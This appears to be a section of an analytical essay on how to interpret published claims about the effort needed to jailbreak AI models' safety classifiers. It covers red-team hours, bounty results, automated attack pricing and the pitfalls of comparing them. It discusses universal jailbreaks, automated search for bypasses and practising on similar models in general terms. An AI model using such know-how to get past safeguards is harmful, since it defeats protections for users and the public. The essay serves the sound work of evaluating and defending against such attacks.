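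The new version, Fable 5.1, came out in September and now lets users search for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained with a jailbreak in June therefore no longer requires one, and any measure of the effort needed to get it applies only to the old version.

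## Judging what an effort claim establishes

Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of its release, Amazon's researchers easily got past part of them. These results are compatible because failed and successful attacks support different kinds of conclusion.

### Upper and lower limits

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the least effort needed to break a safeguard. If someone breaks it in 6 hours, an attacker with the same skill, knowledge, access and luck can break it in 6 hours or less. No later test of that version can raise the limit. But the limit is valid only if the 6 hours include all of the attacker's work, such as practice on other models.

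An unsuccessful attack supports a lower limit on the effort needed to defeat a safeguard, but only for attackers who search in the same way. Suppose 100 people each spend 20 hours rewording requests by hand, and all of them fail. Their 2,000 hours provide almost no evidence of how long someone would need with a program that tries something none of them thought of. That person might succeed in an hour, which would become the new upper limit for anyone who can get the program.

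In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson showed with a simple calculation how little even a vast amount of testing may achieve. Suppose a large program has 1 million bugs, and each takes an average of 1 billion hours to find. An attacker with a day job can search for 1,000 hours a year. The tester who has to stop him has the source code, dozens of experts and 10 million hours a year.

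With so many bugs, someone finds one in every 1,000 hours of searching. The attacker therefore finds about one bug a year and the tester about 10,000. But the chance that the tester has found the attacker's bug is only

1 − exp(−10,000,000/1,000,000,000) ≈ 1%.

In Anderson's paper, the tester finds 100,000 bugs in a year and has a 10% chance of finding the attacker's bug, but this would require ten times as many hours of testing as he assumes. His argument still works with the corrected figures. At the 10,000,000 hours a year he assumes, the tester would need 69 years for an even chance of finding that bug, and by then the attacker would have found about 69 bugs.

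The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose the program also has 1,000 easier bugs that take 1,000,000 hours each to find (these figures are also invented). The attacker now finds two bugs a year, one of them easy. The tester finds nearly all the easy bugs in the first year, and after the developer fixes them, the attacker is back to finding one bug a year. Testing has halved the number of bugs he finds each year, but he can still get in with the one that remains.

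Anderson considers three things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than the defence requires. One repair may also remove many bugs at once, or the developer can make the security-critical part of the program small enough to search completely.

For AI safeguards, the second way is the most promising, because a classifier trained on one jailbreak may also block many similar ones. However, the GPT-5.6 tests suggest that one repair doesn't always block enough jailbreaks. The third way hardly applies, because nobody can list all of a classifier's mistakes, even if it is much smaller than the model it guards.

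The attacker in Anderson's example also searches his own copy of the program in private. Someone attacking a closed AI model has to send his attempts to the developer, which may notice and ban him. The calculation therefore fits open-weight models better than closed ones.

### Whether software is too brittle to rate

Some security researchers argue that software is too brittle for the kind of rating that safes get. One mistake can open a program completely, even if the rest is well built, and exploiting it may take almost no effort. Extra layers add little if attackers can defeat them one at a time, because the total effort is then just the sum of the small efforts needed for each layer. Attackers can also buy a copy of the system and probe each layer offline. On this view, nobody can measure a system's strength until designers know how to build layers whose difficulties multiply.

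Much of this applies to AI safeguards. A universal jailbreak bypasses safeguards across a whole domain at once, and other people can reuse it within minutes. Attackers can also sometimes defeat the layers separately.

But the premise that each layer takes almost no effort to break no longer holds for the best-protected systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on one of their systems, the only jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions took 100 hours to find. Attackers also cannot probe a closed model's real classifier offline, though they can practise on a similar model.

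Brittleness is therefore a good reason to expect a rating to collapse suddenly, but separate figures for finding and reusing a jailbreak can still be meaningful.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security. We can observe that a system is insecure when somebody breaks it, but we can't observe that it is secure, because somebody may still break it later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online shop for 15 years without incident, but someone who believes that longer passwords are necessary can reply that he has been lucky so far.

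Claims that a measure improves security are nearly as hard to refute. If people who follow the advice suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, the measure's supporters can say that the attackers found another route, or that such attacks are too rare to show up in the data. So new evidence can add to the list of recommended measures but never shorten it. Herley cites a calculation that a person who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

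An effort claim mostly avoids this problem because it is a claim that safeguards are sufficient to hold off certain attackers for a certain time. Herley accepts that claims of sufficiency are testable, since a successful attack contradicts them. If the claim is about a probability, contradicting it may take more than one success. Suppose a developer claims that at most 5% of novices will succeed within 40 hours, and six novices try. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one succeeds is up to 26%, so one success is weak evidence against it. Two or more successes would be strong evidence, since the chance of that is at most about 3%.

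The conditions have to be precise for this to work. If a developer says its safeguards stop "all but the most determined attackers", it can describe anyone who gets through as unusually determined.

Herley's objection does apply to claims about how much protection a model needs. Suppose someone says that a model is unsafe unless a jailbreak takes at least 40 hours. A few years without a successful attack wouldn't refute this. In the earlier worked example of expected harm, the model without safeguards led to 0.16 successful attacks a year. It would take almost 19 years without a successful attack to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was lower.

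A developer can still test whether a particular layer adds anything by switching it off for some testers and comparing their times with those of testers who face it. If both groups take equally long, the layer probably does little to slow people like them. The developer then has a reason to remove it, since it may also block harmless requests. The test doesn't show whether more effort leads to less harm.

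### Weak validation

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) reviewed work published between 1981 and 2008 that tried to quantify security. It classified the work by its assumptions and how it was checked, among other things. It concluded that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear", and that it was also unclear which results held for systems in operation.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* replies that "security" is too broad a term for this verdict. Health can't be reduced to a correct number either, but many aspects of it are worth measuring. Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans, in *Measuring Security*, point out that every security metric requires assumptions and abstractions. A narrow metric, such as the time experts take to find a universal jailbreak, at least requires fewer of them than a metric for security as a whole.

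Verendel's criticism applies fully to the more elaborate methods, such as adding up points for an attack or calculating expected harm, because their results depend on assumptions that few people have tested. It applies less to a timed attack, which is a direct measurement that another team can repeat. But the published times come from hired experts, bounty hunters and software, so they don't show how long criminals take.

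A developer could check its effort figure by using it to forecast how many jailbreaks users will find. In the earlier invented example, a jailbreak takes 5,000 hours to find on average and users spend 2,000 hours a week looking, which implies about 21 new jailbreaks a year. If the developer counts 60, either the effort figure or the estimate of time spent looking is wrong.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper proposed for scientific theories and Imre Lakatos for mathematical theorems. For an effort claim, each break should lead the developer to correct the figure or add a condition. The bounty result for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, for example, needs the condition that attackers resemble the bounty's participants.

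### Whether comparisons are safer

The ratio between two systems' effort figures can be right even when both figures are wrong. If real attackers would need 30 hours to break one system and 90 to break another, testers who work three times as fast on both will record 10 and 30 hours, and the second system will still appear three times as strong as the first.

Timm and colleagues argue that, for attackers without FAR.AI's software, FAR.AI's dollar prices indicate relative difficulty rather than absolute cost. Their own checks partly support this, because the ratio between two models' prices was much more stable than the prices themselves. When they varied the number of trial requests an attacker sends before a full test, the median price for Grok 4.5 ranged from $122 to $925, but Gemini 3.1 Pro always cost between 2.3 and 3.6 times as much.

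However, all of these prices come from the same collection of attacks. A different kind of attack might reverse the order, as in this invented example:

| Method of attack | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert working by hand | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| Automated search | $300 | $900 |

System A is stronger against the expert, and System B is stronger against the program. A developer could also move up a ranking by training its classifier on the techniques in a published test, even if the classifier got no better at stopping other attacks.

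The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of attack. Cunningham and colleagues found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate per query in their single-classifier and two-stage systems, but participants needed less time to find them in the two-stage system, an average of 33 hours. The two-stage system therefore looks weaker when effort is measured in hours, even though the two are about equally strong when it is measured in queries.

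Cunningham and colleagues also rank their final version first partly because its quickest serious break took longer to find than any other system's. That comparison favours systems with few breaks. The final version had only one, at 30 hours, while the oldest system had 13. If each break took 30 hours on average, with a constant chance of success per hour, the quickest of 13 would take about 2.3 hours on average. The final version would therefore probably rank first on this measure even if its breaks took no longer to find, on average, than the oldest system's.

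Ratios are also unreliable if the grader makes different mistakes on different models. When FAR.AI first checked its automated grader, the grader had missed all five of the GPT-5.5 answers that human labellers counted as successes. In a second, blind review, the labellers decided that none of the five was a success. They may well have been right, but they reviewed only the cases in which the labels and the grader disagreed, so the review could raise the grader's measured accuracy but not lower it.

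### Three kinds of published claim

Most published claims about attacker effort take one of three forms.

| Claim | Strongest conclusion it supports | Commonest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| An expert broke the system in 7 hours | Someone with that expert's skill, knowledge and access can break this version in 7 hours or less, with the same luck | Attackers need 7 hours |
| Nobody broke the system in 3,000 hours | Similar people who search in similar ways, for about as long each, will rarely break this version | An attacker needs 3,000 hours, or cannot break it at all |
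| Breaking the system costs at least $14,200 | Attackers who draw at random from the same collection of attacks will pay at least this much on average | No attacker can break it for less |

#### Hours until a break

Davies reported a time of 7 hours for one of the models his team broke. For the oldest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, four jailbreaks got it to answer every question, and the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours. Such averages leave out the people who failed, so they can make a system look much weaker against ordinary attackers than it is.

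For the final version, the finder spent 30 hours, so the least effort needed is at most that. All participants together spent 1,736 hours for that one success, 58 times as much. A developer should publish both figures.

#### No break in a stated number of hours

Sharma and colleagues cautiously chose "over 3,000" hours as their headline number, which is close to the low end of their estimate and well below the central figure of 4,720.

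The same summary also says that the classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, but that figure is for a more practical version of the system. People spent the thousands of hours attacking a strict prototype. The paper used automated tests for the practical version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. A reader could easily conclude that a single system had both withstood thousands of hours of attack and barely inconvenienced users.

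The definition of a break can also change between papers. Sharma and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to work on the "vast majority" of questions, but Cunningham and colleagues cite them as requiring only "a majority". The one serious weakness in Cunningham and colleagues' final version produced answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it could count as universal under the looser wording. They avoid this problem by stating as their main result that no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Shortening this to "no universal jailbreak" makes the claim stronger.

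#### A minimum in dollars

The prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* don't represent what anyone would pay on a market. That explanation comes further down the page, after the sentence "Every frontier AI model has a price to break". A reader who remembers only that sentence will take $14,000 for the market price of a jailbreak, although FAR.AI never found one for the two strongest models.

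The page also says that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold, from $58 to more than $14,000. The ratio depends on the size of the test because the larger figure grows with it. With 100 random combinations instead of 1,000, the ratio would have been about 24.

The two prices also come from different methods. The $14,200 limit appears to assume that the attacker tests every candidate in full. By that method, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 costs $719 to $954 in the domains where FAR.AI found a jailbreak, so jailbreaking the strongest models costs at least 15 to 20 times as much. The true ratio may be well over 100, but this test can't establish that.

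### Questions to ask about a claim

Anderson thought that bad incentives explained many poor security evaluations. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Under the Common Criteria, the maker pays the laboratory and can look for one that asks fewer questions. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases under the Common Criteria, and the scheme hadn't worked satisfactorily in any of them. An AI developer that hires its own red team has a similar incentive to choose an undemanding one, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a successful attack.

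A reader of an effort claim should therefore ask:

- **Who chose the attackers?** A developer can get a good result by inviting weak ones. Look for people who have broken its earlier systems.
- **Who paid them, and for what?** A team that hopes for more work from the developer may be reluctant to embarrass it. Attackers who earn too little may stop early.
- **Are the tested safeguards the deployed ones?** Compare the versions, the settings and the share of harmless requests that each blocks.
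- **What counted as a break?** Check how many questions the attackers had to get answered, in how much detail, and whether the developer set the definition before the test.
- **What could the attackers see and use?** Inside information makes a break easier, while a ban on automated tools or published jailbreaks makes it harder.
- **How many people tried, and for how long each?** A hundred people who work for 20 hours each provide different evidence from two who work for 1,000.
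- **What happened to the failures and the excluded results?** The developer should report the hours of everyone who failed, and any break it left out, with the reason.
- **Which kinds of attack did nobody try?** The lower limit doesn't cover them.
- **When did the test take place?** A new model, a looser classifier or a newly published attack may have made the figure out of date.
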